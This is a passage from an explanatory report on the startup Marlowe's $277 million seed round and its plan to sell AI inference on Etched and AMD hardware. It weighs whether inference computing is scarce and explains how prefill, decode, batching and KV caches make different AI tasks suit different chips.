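# Marlowe's $277 million seed round and its plan to run AI on non-Nvidia chips

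## What Marlowe announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Marlowe is an American startup that plans to build and operate data centres for running artificial intelligence (AI) models, starting with chips from companies other than Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. On 23 November 2026 it announced $277 million in seed funding. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors, and most raise a few million dollars. *Marlowe raises a $277M seed* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, reported that the venture capital firm Accel led the round at a valuation of $1.15 billion. Two former Microsoft executives, Dan Lewis and Kutta Srinivasan, founded Marlowe in May 2026 and kept it out of public view until the announcement. The company is unrelated to Stanford's Marlowe, a cluster of 248 Nvidia processors described on the university's *Research Focus* page.

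Marlowe published the $277 million figure itself, but the valuation came out through the press. Stanciuc credits the valuation to the technology news site GeekWire, while *Susan brothers in next generation AI infrastructure venture* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, credits it to Bloomberg. *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026) reports that GeekWire got the number from the company, so the valuation is Marlowe's own figure even though two news organisations carried it.

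The $277 million also includes money from an earlier, smaller round led by Eclipse, another venture firm, according to *Marlowe Raises $277 Million to Build AI Factories* (Faisal, 2026). Investors therefore probably paid somewhat less than $277 million at the $1.15 billion valuation, though Marlowe has not said how much each round raised.

### Inference, and what Marlowe would sell

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights through a computation called training before anyone uses the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Every question to a chatbot requires inference, and so does every program an AI agent writes. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For any one model, the amount of computing a request needs depends largely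 on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

After a model is trained, inference continues for as long as the model has users. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the consulting firm Deloitte estimated inference would take roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. The estimate helps explain why a new company might leave training out of its plans, though it doesn't show that computing for inference is in short supply.

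Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The most familiar accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which programmers can adapt to many kinds of work. Nvidia designs its GPUs for both training and inference. Etched, the American startup supplying Marlowe's first site, designed its chip only for inference. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Etched's claim that this choice allowed a more efficient design. AMD, Marlowe's other supplier of processors, makes general-purpose GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's.

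Both suppliers sell rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of accelerators, ordinary processors and network links that the maker designs and sells as a single machine. AMD (2026) says its Helios rack combines MI455X GPUs with EPYC server processors, Pensando networking and ROCm software, all made by AMD. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, according to a technology blog's account of the funding (Nexithon Technologies, *Marlowe's $277M and the Multi-Silicon Bet on AI Inference*, 2026). Etched ships its chips in custom racks with its own cooling parts and links between chips. Because the suppliers settle much of the engineering before delivery, Marlowe has less to redesign and its own work shifts towards the software and the building that houses the racks.

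A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Marlowe fits this definition, since it plans to buy accelerators and sell computing capacity on them, but it prefers to call itself a "multi-silicon AI factory". "Multi-silicon" means that the accelerators come from several makers, and "AI factory" is an industry phrase for a data centre whose product is tokens. Marlowe says it differs from an ordinary neocloud by fitting each installation to a class of work. For each class, it would set a target response time and choose the mix of ordinary processors and GPUs, taking into account the size of the model and the customer's sensitivity to price. Its software would then send each incoming request to suitable hardware.

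In *Marlowe opens markets for AI processors*, the chip analyst Peddie (2026) looks at the same business from the chipmakers' side. A company with a new accelerator has to pay for supporting software, adapt existing models to run on the chip, find customers and show that it performs in daily use. Marlowe proposes to take over part of that work. It would be the chipmaker's customer, and a business that wanted to try an unfamiliar chip could buy ready-to-use computing capacity from Marlowe without employing its own specialists.

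Marlowe states its aims in tokens per watt and tokens per dollar. Tokens per watt is shorthand for the tokens a machine produces each second for each watt of power it draws. Because a watt is one joule of energy per second, the measure equals tokens per joule. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a machine draws 100 kilowatts and writes 200,000 tokens a second. It produces two tokens per joule. If a site could feed 20 megawatts to such machines, it would produce 40 million tokens a second:

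20,000,000 joules per second × 2 tokens per joule = 40,000,000 tokens per second.

At four tokens per joule the same site would produce 80 million. Operators often have to wait years for a larger grid connection, so increasing tokens per joule may be the only quick way to get more output from a site. A tokens-per-joule figure is only meaningful for a named model, because a small model does much less arithmetic per token than a large one and so produces more tokens per joule on the same hardware. Marlowe projects two to three times more tokens per watt and per dollar than conventional GPU clouds achieve, but it has published no production results to compare with that projection.

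### Founders, board and investors

GeekWire traced the career of Lewis, the chief executive, in an article written before the startup had a public name, when his LinkedIn profile described it only as "the supply chain for intelligence". He studied cognitive science at Yale, was an executive at Wavii, a machine-learning startup that Google bought in 2013, and worked on product personalisation at Amazon. He then co-founded Convoy, an online marketplace that used machine learning to match lorry drivers with companies shipping goods. Convoy set prices and looked for loads to fill lorries that would otherwise have driven home empty. Its value reached nearly $4 billion, but it closed in 2023 during a long freight slump. Lewis joined Microsoft in February 2025 as a chief product officer for enterprise AI, rose to corporate vice president and left in the spring of 2026. His work there included Copilot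 Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents.

Like Convoy, which stood between shippers and drivers and tried to waste less of the drivers' capacity, Marlowe would stand between chipmakers and companies that use AI and try to get more out of each chip and each watt. But Convoy mostly arranged the use of other people's lorries, whereas Marlowe intends to buy the accelerators and networking equipment itself. If demand for its service fell, Marlowe would still have to pay for the machines.

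Srinivasan, the chief technology officer, was a corporate vice president at Microsoft and its company-wide technical lead for AI infrastructure. He had earlier worked on DirectX, Microsoft's software for graphics and games, then at the games company Valve, on machine-learning infrastructure at Facebook, and in technical leadership at LinkedIn. The two men's backgrounds make their division of labour fairly clear. Lewis has built products and sold them to businesses, and Srinivasan has run the kind of machines Marlowe wants to operate, at a far larger scale than it now plans.

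Three other people helped start the company. Lior Susan, founder and chief executive of Eclipse, which led the earlier investment, is executive chairman. His brother Ido Susan, who founded and runs DriveNets, an Israeli company that makes networking technology for data centres and telecoms operators, sits on Marlowe's board and, according to Globes, is active in its operations. The role of Chris Ré, an AI researcher at Stanford University, is less clear. Globes writes that Lewis and Srinivasan founded Marlowe in collaboration with Ré and the Susan brothers, while Nexithon Technologies describes Ré as an adviser. The two descriptions are compatible, and no report gives him an executive post.

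Besides Accel and Eclipse, the venture investors include Bessemer, Altimeter, Atreides, Journey, Valor, Emergence Capital, Pitango and Neo. Individual investors include Henry Kravis, co-founder of the investment firm KKR; Assaf Rappaport, who founded the cloud-security company Wiz; the chief executives of Uber, Box, Dropbox and the security company Palo Alto Networks; and former heads of LinkedIn and Expedia. Some of these people run companies that could become buyers of inference, though no report connects any of them with the contracts Marlowe has signed. Neither Etched nor AMD appears on the published lists of investors, which are incomplete.

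Marlowe has about 30 employees in Bellevue, Washington, and Redwood City, California. The company plans to spend much of the new money on chips, networking equipment and running its sites, and some on hiring more engineers.

### The planned sites

Marlowe has announced two data centres and has a letter of intent for a third. A letter of intent states that the parties plan to reach an agreement, but it usually doesn't oblige them to do so. The first data centre will use Etched's hardware. Marlowe said it would open in December 2026 and mainly serve a large AI coding company, which Marlowe did not name. A larger data centre with AMD's Helios racks is to follow in the second quarter of 2027.

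Three customers have signed agreements for computing capacity, and the coding company is presumably one of them. Marlowe has not named the customers or, as Peddie notes, disclosed how much capacity each agreement covers. It may have sold nearly everything it plans to build, or two of the customers may have agreed only to a small trial. The length of the contracts would matter as much as their size, since a lender or later investor would want to know whether the income will last long enough to cover the cost of the chips.

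Each site is to draw tens of megawatts, which could mean anything from about 20 to 90 or so. AMD markets Helios for installations ranging from a single rack to clusters of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), so a 50-megawatt site would be a twentieth of the largest size. The founders told GeekWire that they want to prove the approach at this modest scale before they finance more capacity, one site at a time.

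The Etched site does not appear to have opened yet. Peddie still described the installations as plans on 1 December, and no report of an opening had appeared by 5 December. Marlowe's own date allows it the whole month, so this is not evidence of a delay. Every statement about the site's performance is still a forecast. Srinivasan has said that it will be one of the earliest production sites for Etched's clusters, and AMD launched Helios only in 2026. Marlowe will be using products with a short record in daily use at both sites, and its own staff will have to find many of the faults.

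Accounts differ on how much of the work Marlowe will do alone. Faisal writes that it designs, builds and operates the sites itself. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, *Колишні топменеджери Microsoft залучили $277 млн на стартап Marlowe* (2026), the company is launching its data centres with partners and also helping customers finance infrastructure. Working with partners seems more likely, at least for the December site. A company that began in May could hardly find land, obtain a grid connection and put up a building of this size by the end of the year, so the natural solution would be to use existing space that already has power. Marlowe would then design what goes inside the hall more than the hall itself.

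Broadcom's role in the plan is very probably networking. Nexithon Technologies lists Broadcom with Etched and AMD as a source of chips, but later in the same article writes that Marlowe is working with Broadcom "for networking". Broadcom helps large companies design their own accelerators, and it also makes the switch chips that carry data between servers. The networking statement is the more specific of the two, and neither planned site has a Broadcom accelerator in it. Peddie and Globes, who describe the hardware for both sites, mention only Etched and AMD as makers of the processors. It is less clear what Broadcom would supply, especially for the AMD site, because Helios racks come with AMD's own Pensando networking.

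Marlowe has left Nvidia chips out of its first two data centres but has not ruled them out for later sites. This is consistent with its promise to use the best chip for each task, which would require it to buy from Nvidia whenever Nvidia's chip was the best.

The "multi-silicon" label is also premature in one respect, because each of the two sites, as Marlowe has described them, relies on accelerators from a single maker. The December site can show whether Etched's machines serve a coding company well, but not whether sending different requests to different chips helps, since it will have only one kind of accelerator. Testing that idea has to wait at least until the AMD site opens, and customers would then have to accept having their requests divided between two locations.

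### The premises of the plan

Lewis and Srinivasan trace the idea to their time at Microsoft. "We were always oversold, effectively sold out," Lewis said of the computing available for inference there, and managers kept having to move chips from one team to another. The founders also recall that some of Microsoft's non-Nvidia chips were underused during the same period. Marlowe's plan is mostly an attempt to explain why chips were underused during a shortage, and to profit from that mismatch. The case rests on six premises.

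1. Computing for inference is scarce. Marlowe argues that demand is growing faster than supply and that dependence on one chipmaker holds back the whole industry. These are separate claims, and the shortage could be real even if its main cause were electricity or memory chips.

2. Different tasks suit different chips. A coding agent that reworks a large body of software, a voice assistant that must reply within a second and an analyst's request to summarise a 500-page filing put different demands on hardware. Marlowe needs the differences to be large enough to repay the trouble of running several kinds of machine. If one chip came first or a close second at everything, a data centre full of that chip would be simpler and probably cheaper.

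3. The chosen hardware can be made to work well. According to the founders, engineers at Microsoft put most of their software effort into Nvidia's GPUs, and some of the other processors could not run newly released models. Marlowe takes this to be a lack of engineering work, which it can supply. The rival explanation is that the chips were worse, in which case extra work would recover only part of the gap.

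4. Tuning every layer multiplies output. Marlowe estimates that gains of 10% to 20% in each layer of a data centre, from the chips to the software, would compound into the projected two- to threefold advantage. How much Marlowe needs this depends on how scarce computing is. In a severe shortage customers will pay for any capacity that works, and in a glut they will ask why they should leave Nvidia without a large saving.

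5. The sites can be financed. Accelerators and data centres cost far more than software, and $277 million has to cover equipment for the first sites as well as the staff. Further growth depends on persuading lenders or investors to pay for each new site, and they will probably want to see the Etched machines earning money first.

6. A company between chipmaker and customer can keep an advantage. Etched and AMD both have strong reasons to make their own chips easier to use, and each improvement they release to everyone removes some of the work that Marlowe hopes to charge for. AMD's head of AI, Vamsi Boppana, has praised Marlowe as a partner that "optimizes across our full stack". AMD has also backed TensorWave, a cloud company that runs only on AMD's chips and could sell to the same customers.

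## Is computing for inference scarce, and is Nvidia the cause?

There is fairly good evidence for the shortage Marlowe describes, but weaker evidence that dependence on Nvidia causes it. AMD and Etched depend on some of the same suppliers as Nvidia, and a customer who switches from Nvidia still needs memory chips and electricity.

### The evidence for a shortage

The most specific estimate comes from Nvidia. In late August its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that annual revenue could double the following year if supply allowed. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, estimated that customers' needs would exceed what the world's factories can produce for Nvidia by roughly $100 billion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said the company "needs a lot more" supply.

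Nvidia's growth forecasts help to put that gap in proportion. The company had forecast growth of 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and in November it raised the figure to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. If customers would still buy enough to double its revenue, Nvidia expects to meet seven-eighths of the demand:

1.75 ÷ 2.00 = 0.875.

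An eighth of demand is a very large amount of computing to leave unmet, and the forecast covers most of the period when Marlowe plans to open its first sites. But the forecast also means that most buyers will get most of what they want from Nvidia. Some will prefer to wait for the rest rather than try an unfamiliar chip.

Kress's figure may be too high. Nvidia benefits when investors and customers believe that everyone wants more of its chips, and buyers who expect a queue often order more than they need. Martin also writes that Nvidia increasingly uses its financial strength to turn demand into sales, including sales to AI labs. An order that a lab can afford only with Nvidia's help is weaker evidence of demand than one the lab could pay for alone.

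Actual sales are harder to inflate. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing, attributes $60.1 billion of this to the operators of the largest clouds and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Purchases by the second group rose 195%, which implies growth of about 71% among the largest operators. The shortage has therefore not stopped smaller buyers from obtaining Nvidia hardware. Many of Marlowe's neocloud rivals are presumably in this second group.

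Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in total revenue for the current quarter, which has an extra week. That is about $9.3 billion a week, only 4% more than the $8.9 billion a week it took in during the October quarter, after 20% growth the quarter before. In a shortage, sales can grow only as fast as production, so the slowdown may mean Nvidia's suppliers are near their limit. It could also mean that demand is easing or that Nvidia's forecast is cautious. The raised forecast for the following year makes easing demand the least likely explanation.

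It is unclear how much of the unmet demand is for inference, because Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Deloitte's estimate of inference's share of computing implies that inference used half as much computing as training in 2023 and twice as much in 2026. If that is roughly right, a good part of the unmet demand must be for inference. Training and inference also compete for the same GPUs, so an inference chip could ease a training shortage by freeing GPUs.

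Lewis's description of Microsoft is specifically about inference. According to Nexithon Technologies, the founders heard the same complaint from every product team that relied on a model. Their testimony is useful because Microsoft is among the world's largest buyers of accelerators and still ran short. But both founders had left by the time Marlowe began in May, so their experience doesn't cover late 2026. Shortages inside a company are also hard to interpret, because a team that doesn't pay the full price of its chips has little reason to limit its requests, and the company can then be "oversold" at almost any level of supply.

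The hourly price of renting a GPU would be a better test. Renters pay for each hour, so they have less reason to ask for computing they don't need. A real shortage should also keep prices from falling for older chips as well as new ones. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send to an AI model, are harder to interpret. An AI company may impose them because it has run out of chips, or because heavy users of a flat-price subscription would otherwise cost it more than they pay.

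Some buyers have committed to an unproven chip. Converge Digest reported in July that Etched had more than $1 billion in customer commitments, when its first production racks were only due to ship that summer. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about that much in a day. The commitments support Marlowe's belief that customers will consider alternatives to Nvidia, but they are too small to make much difference to the overall shortage.

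### Nvidia's share and its prices

Data centres account for about 93% of Nvidia's sales. This figure differs from Nvidia's share of the accelerator market, which is measured against an industry total and depends on what that total includes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia sells $80 billion worth of accelerators in a year and its competitors sell $20 billion. Cloud companies also build $25 billion worth to their own designs for their own data centres, as Google does with many of its chips. Nvidia then has 80% of the accelerators sold on the open market but 64% of all accelerators produced. Its share of computing power would probably be lower still if its customers pay more for the same amount of work. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment and other parts of complete racks, so dividing it by a total for chips alone would exaggerate its share.

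Even a very high share would show only that the industry depends on Nvidia. That dependence would cause the shortage only if Nvidia were producing less than it could, or if something about its position kept other companies' chips from being used.

The first possibility is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's results. The company doubled its revenue in a year and says it wants more supply than it can get. But its prices are high. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter, so customers paid about four times what the products cost Nvidia to make and deliver. A company with close competitors could hardly charge so much. Dependence on Nvidia makes computing expensive, and a credible alternative could lower the price even if it didn't add to the supply.

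Marlowe has better evidence for the second possibility. The underused processors that the founders recall from Microsoft had already been built, and a data centre could already power them. If better software had put them to work, Microsoft would have gained capacity without waiting for suppliers. Nvidia's long-established CUDA software would then partly cause the shortage, because it draws engineers' attention away from hardware that companies already own.

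But Marlowe plans to buy new racks from Etched and AMD, not to use idle chips in other companies' data centres. The new racks need factory capacity, memory and power like any others. Marlowe's argument about wasted chips would apply to its own sites only if Etched and AMD had hardware that other customers couldn't use well, or could make more as soon as a customer wanted it.

### From the chip factory to the grid

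An accelerator goes through several stages before it can process a request. Nvidia, AMD and Etched design their own accelerators, but the chips share some manufacturers and requirements.

| Stage | Nvidia | AMD | Etched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, 3-nanometre process for its new Rubin GPUs | TSMC, 2-nanometre process for the main computing parts of the MI455X | TSMC, N4P process |
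| Advanced packaging | TSMC and partners | TSMC and partners | Supplier not public |
| High-bandwidth memory | The few companies that make it | The same companies | Probably the same companies |
| Racks | Own design | Own design | Own design |
| Power | Grid connection or on-site generation | The same | The same |

TSMC is a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, AMD and Etched all use it, but their newest products need different production processes, and a factory can't switch freely between them. According to Converge Digest, Etched's first chip uses N4P, which belongs to an older generation than the processes Nvidia and AMD use for their latest GPUs. Nvidia's previous GPUs, Blackwell, use a process closely related to N4P, so Etched may find it easier to get factory time as Nvidia moves production to its latest GPUs, Rubin. AMD uses the 2-nanometre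 process, so it competes less directly with Nvidia for factory time, but it has to compete with the makers of phone processors.

Advanced packaging joins the finished processor to its memory. The packager sets them side by side on a thin base with many fine connections, so data moves between them much faster than across an ordinary circuit board. The work needs specialised equipment, and capacity takes time to expand. AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC for much of this packaging, so AMD can't fully escape a packaging shortage by using a different fabrication process.

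High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the accelerator. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In July, *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure* (Liang, 2026) referred to a shortage. Nvidia could be relaxed about the shortage partly because it had ordered so far ahead. By August it had $160 billion of memory commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

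Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers have since risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. At the October quarter's gross margin, Nvidia's products cost it about $29 billion a quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, so it will use the supplies sooner. Still, few companies could commit so much money, and suppliers that have committed output to Nvidia have less to sell to others. Martin similarly writes that Nvidia's financial strength contributes to shortages across the industry.

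This partly supports Marlowe's complaint about one chipmaker, but it also weakens the case for the proposed remedy. Suppose memory companies can make enough HBM for 1,000 accelerators a month, and Nvidia has reserved enough for 900. If AMD buys the memory for 100 of those 900, its customers get 100 more accelerators, but the total is still 1,000. Total output rises only if AMD's chips produce more tokens than Nvidia's from the same amount of memory. Over several years, more competition might persuade memory companies to build more factories, but Nvidia's long commitments also give them a reason to build.

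Etched may have some help getting memory. SK hynix, which SiliconANGLE describes as the world's largest supplier of memory for AI chips, invested in Etched in July. The investment gives SK hynix a stake in Etched's success, but no published report describes a guaranteed supply of memory.

Another brand is most likely to add capacity at the rack stage. Each company designs its own racks, so a delay with Nvidia's cooling parts or cables needn't delay Etched. But different companies' racks can contain power supplies and other components from the same makers. The brand of rack also doesn't affect how long a data centre operator waits for a grid connection.

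### When power is the limit

Marlowe responds to the grid problem by promising more tokens per watt. This works where power is the limit, but the same improvement can have quite different effects where chips are scarce.

Take a site with 50 megawatts available for accelerators. Each accelerator draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the rack, and produces 2,000 tokens a second. The site has room for 50,000 of them, which together produce 100 million tokens a second at two tokens per joule. All these numbers are invented. Now suppose engineers cut each accelerator's power to 0.8 kilowatts without changing its output. Efficiency rises to 2.5 tokens per joule, and the operator can fit 62,500 accelerators within the same 50 megawatts:

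62,500 × 2,000 = 125,000,000 tokens per second.

Lowering each accelerator's power use raises the site's output only if the operator can buy another 12,500 accelerators. If it could obtain only 30,000, the site would still produce 60 million tokens a second but use less electricity. If better software instead raised each accelerator's output to 2,500 tokens a second while its power stayed at 1 kilowatt, efficiency would again be 2.5 tokens per joule, but the 30,000 accelerators would produce 75 million tokens a second. Getting more work from each chip therefore adds output whether chips or power are scarce, while lowering its power use does so only when power is the limit and more chips are available.

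Marlowe's projected gains in tokens per watt, which it may not achieve, would therefore be most useful if they came mainly from producing more tokens with each accelerator. An operator short of power would want the most efficient machine, whoever made it, so a power shortage favours AMD or Etched only if their racks produce more tokens per watt than Nvidia's when running the same model.

Other companies are looking for unused power instead. Nexithon Technologies describes a startup called Torus Foundry, which installs modular computing equipment where the grid has spare capacity. In *Accelerating Inference* (2026), Etched estimates that under 1% of the world's population has access to the most advanced models, and argues that wider access will take both more tokens per watt and many gigawatts of power. Greater efficiency can also make tokens cheaper, which can lead people to use more of them.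 Operators would then soon want larger grid connections anyway.

### Which limit binds

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the main limit on new AI computing is probably the production of accelerators and their components, with memory the most likely bottleneck. Nvidia says it could sell considerably more than its suppliers can support. If power were already the limit almost everywhere, its customers would have little use for the extra racks. This isn't conclusive, because a cloud company may order racks well before it finishes the building that will hold them, and some of today's orders could end up waiting for electricity.

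Nvidia's cost forecast also points to components as a cause of the scarcity. The company expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, which means it would spend about 28 or 29 cents of each dollar of sales on production, up from 25. Blackwood cites rising memory costs and more complex systems as concerns for Nvidia. Nvidia has a lot of influence over its prices, so a lower margin may mean that its suppliers are collecting more of the money that scarcity brings.

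Power is more likely to be the limit at particular sites, especially where an operator already has chips or firm delivery dates. If Marlowe moves into buildings that already have power, its first sites will depend more on how much memory and factory capacity Etched and AMD had reserved before Marlowe placed its orders than on power.

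## Why different AI tasks suit different chips

Marlowe hopes to get more tokens from scarce chips and power by running each kind of task on the hardware that suits it. The idea has a sound technical basis, because a language model answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode, and each puts the heaviest load on a different part of the chip.

### Prefill and decode

During prefill the model reads the whole prompt at once. Most of the model's layers have an attention step, which relates each token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token on its own. In the attention step the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The chip keeps these in memory as the KV (key-value) cache because the model will need them again to process later tokens. Since all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the chip can fetch a layer's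 weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so it spends most of prefill on arithmetic.

Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. In decode, the model writes the rest one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip runs only the newest token through the layers and reads the earlier keys and values from the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again. But for every token it has to fetch all the weights from memory, and it does so little arithmetic with each weight that its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

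Prefill largely determines how long a user waits for an answer to begin, and decode determines how fast the answer appears. For *Should You Split Decode?*, Hadidi (2026) built a computer model of inference hardware and calibrated it against published measurements. In this model, doubling a chip's memory bandwidth cut decode time per token by 39% to 49%, while doubling its arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

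### The limits on one chip

Suppose a "dense" model, which uses every weight for every token, has 70 billion weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, the weights take up 70 gigabytes. The model runs on a chip that can read 8 terabytes per second from memory and perform 5 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second (5 petaflops). These figures are close to those of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU.

With a single user, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes for each token it writes:

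8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 114 tokens per second.

The arithmetic would allow far more. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token needs about 140 billion operations:

5,000,000 billion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 35,700 tokens per second.

A single user therefore occupies about a third of one per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Operators use the rest by batching requests, so that the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every request in the batch. Two requests give 228 tokens per second in total, ten give 1,140, and the memory and arithmetic limits meet at about 312 requests (35,700 ÷ 114). Beyond that point the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity, so adding requests slows each response without raising total output. Prefill behaves differently because a single prompt of more than about 312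 tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

This calculation leaves out the KV cache, which the chip also has to read for every token. Requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache. In a common 80-layer design for a 70-billion-weight model, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token of text at 8 bits. If each of the 312 requests has 2,000 tokens, their caches add up to 102 gigabytes, more than the weights. Each step then takes 21.5 milliseconds instead of 8.75, and the chip's total output falls from 35,700 tokens per second to about 14,500.

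The calculation also leaves out communication between chips. When a model is too big for one chip, or would run too slowly on it, the operator splits the model across several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. Chips also run slower than their rated speeds, and how much slower depends heavily on software.

Many recent models also differ from the example by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which the feed-forward step consists of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, selects eight of 256 experts for each token in each such layer. This reduces the arithmetic and, for a lone user, the memory traffic, since each step needs only about 3% of those experts' weights. But different requests use different experts. If the selection were random, a batch of 100 requests would need about 96% of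 them, so most of the saving in memory traffic would disappear. Each expert would also receive only one token in 32 on average, so the batch would have to grow from 312 to about 10,000 for an expert to handle 312 tokens at a time.

No single chip can hold that many conversations. Operators spread the experts over dozens of chips and send each token to its experts and back, which makes the links between chips nearly as important as the memory. Hadidi notes that time is also lost when tokens are split unevenly among the experts, because the other chips may have to wait for the one with the most popular experts. Large groups of closely connected chips therefore suit mixture-of-experts models, and a chip that does well on the dense example could do badly on these models.

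Batching also forces operators to choose between fast answers and cheap ones. With 2,000 tokens of text per request, 20 users of the example chip would each get about 105 tokens per second, and the chip would produce 2,090 in total. With 312 users, each would get 46, less than half the speed, but the chip would produce about seven times as many tokens overall. A startup called Sail has built its business on the slow, cheap end of this range, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Sail gives up real-time response, so it can't run a voice assistant, but it says customers with agents that work for hours often cut their costs by a factor of three to ten. Fortune credits the savings to Sail's software, not to an unusual chip.

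### A voice assistant, a coding agent and a long document

The table uses the same imaginary chip and model to show how much tasks can differ. It assumes that the chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 130 for KV caches, and that it runs at its rated speeds. The voice and document request sizes are invented. The coding agent's request sizes roughly follow the agent traffic recorded in *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the context averaged about 64,000 tokens and more than 71% of answers were shorter than 500 tokens.

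| | Voice reply | One step of a coding agent | Summary of a 500-page filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens |
| Text not yet in the KV cache | 2,000 tokens | 6,400 tokens | 300,000 tokens |
| Length of answer | 50 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Size of KV cache | 0.3 GB | 10.5 GB | 49 GB |
| Requests that fit on the chip | 396 | 12 | 2 |
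| Chip time for prefill | 0.06 s | 0.4 s | 32 s |
| Chip time for decode, in a full batch | 0.003 s | 0.6 s | 10.5 s |

The last row divides decode time among all the requests in the batch, so it measures the chip time each request uses, not how long a user waits.

A voice assistant needs little memory or arithmetic for each reply, but it needs them immediately. Speech uses only three or four tokens per second, so a chip serving a full batch, at about 40 tokens per second for each user, would easily keep up. The hard part is starting the reply within a second, including the time taken to recognise the user's speech. Even a half-second queue would spoil the conversation, so the operator has to keep spare capacity for busy moments. A chip with very fast decode is of limited help unless the model reasons at length before it speaks.

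The coding agent mostly needs memory. It works in many short steps, each of which adds a file, a test result or an error message to a long text the model has already processed. If the operator keeps the KV cache from the previous step, the model processes only the new part. Wang and colleagues found that caches covered 90% of the text on average. Without a cache, prefill in the table would take about 2.9 seconds instead of 0.4. But the cache uses memory, so only 12 agents fit on the chip, and together they generate about 490 tokens per second, a small fraction of the 35,700 that the chip's arithmetic capacity would allow. More memory and more bandwidth would both help. The agent also compiles code and runs tests on ordinary processors, which is probably one reason Marlowe wants to vary the ratio of those processors to GPUs.

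How quickly the agent must respond depends on whether someone is waiting for it. A programmer watching the screen will notice every delay, and a task of 200 five-second steps takes almost 17 minutes. An agent working overnight could run much more slowly. The coding company at Marlowe's first site could have either kind of work or both.

For the long filing, prefill takes about three times as much chip time as decode. Most of the prefill time goes to attention, because the model relates each token to every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. A chip with fast arithmetic and modest memory bandwidth would do well, provided it had enough memory for the 49-gigabyte cache. An analyst may be willing to wait several minutes for the summary, so the operator can run the job when machines are idle. If the analyst then asks twenty follow-up questions, the document is already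 in the cache, and the work starts to resemble the coding agent's.

The table supports Marlowe's premise that tasks make different demands, but much of the difference comes from the length of the text and how the operator uses caches. A model with a more compact KV cache, or a better way of storing caches outside the accelerator, would greatly change the figures in the coding agent's column. Marlowe would have to revise which tasks it assigns to which chips as models change, probably more often than it could replace the chips.

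### How much the chips differ

Across the four classes of accelerator that Hadidi compared, arithmetic speed per unit varied by less than a factor of two, while memory bandwidth varied by a factor of 163 and memory capacity by a factor of 72. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads about 19 terabytes per second and holds nearly 300 gigabytes. A tray of eight Groq 3 LPX chips, which keep their data in fast on-chip memory, reads 1,200 terabytes per second but holds only about 4 gigabytes. An operator would need at least 17 trays to hold the 70-gigabyte model, and Hadidi's estimates imply that they would draw about 51 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 kilowatts for one Rubin.

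Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Infinigence-AI and several universities, tested real machines, comparing systems from five unnamed chipmakers with a server containing eight Nvidia H100s, a GPU launched in 2022. Each system handled the same kind of agent work, with 64,000 input tokens, 90% of them already cached, and 512 output tokens.

| Chip | Prefill, compared with the H100 server | Decode, compared with the H100 server |
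|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 39% |
| B | 44% | 16% |
| C | 42% | 56% |
| D | 25% | 4% |
| E | 81% | 210% |

Chip E is the sort of chip Marlowe needs, slightly behind in prefill and far ahead in decode. The other four were slower than an ageing Nvidia GPU in both phases. An operator might still want them if they were cheap enough, or if it couldn't buy anything better, but matching chips to tasks wouldn't make them fast. Poor software may explain some of the gap. Chip D's 4% in decode is so low that it more likely reflects missing engineering work than the hardware's limit. If so, the result would fit the founders' account of underused chips at Microsoft.

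### Splitting one request between chips

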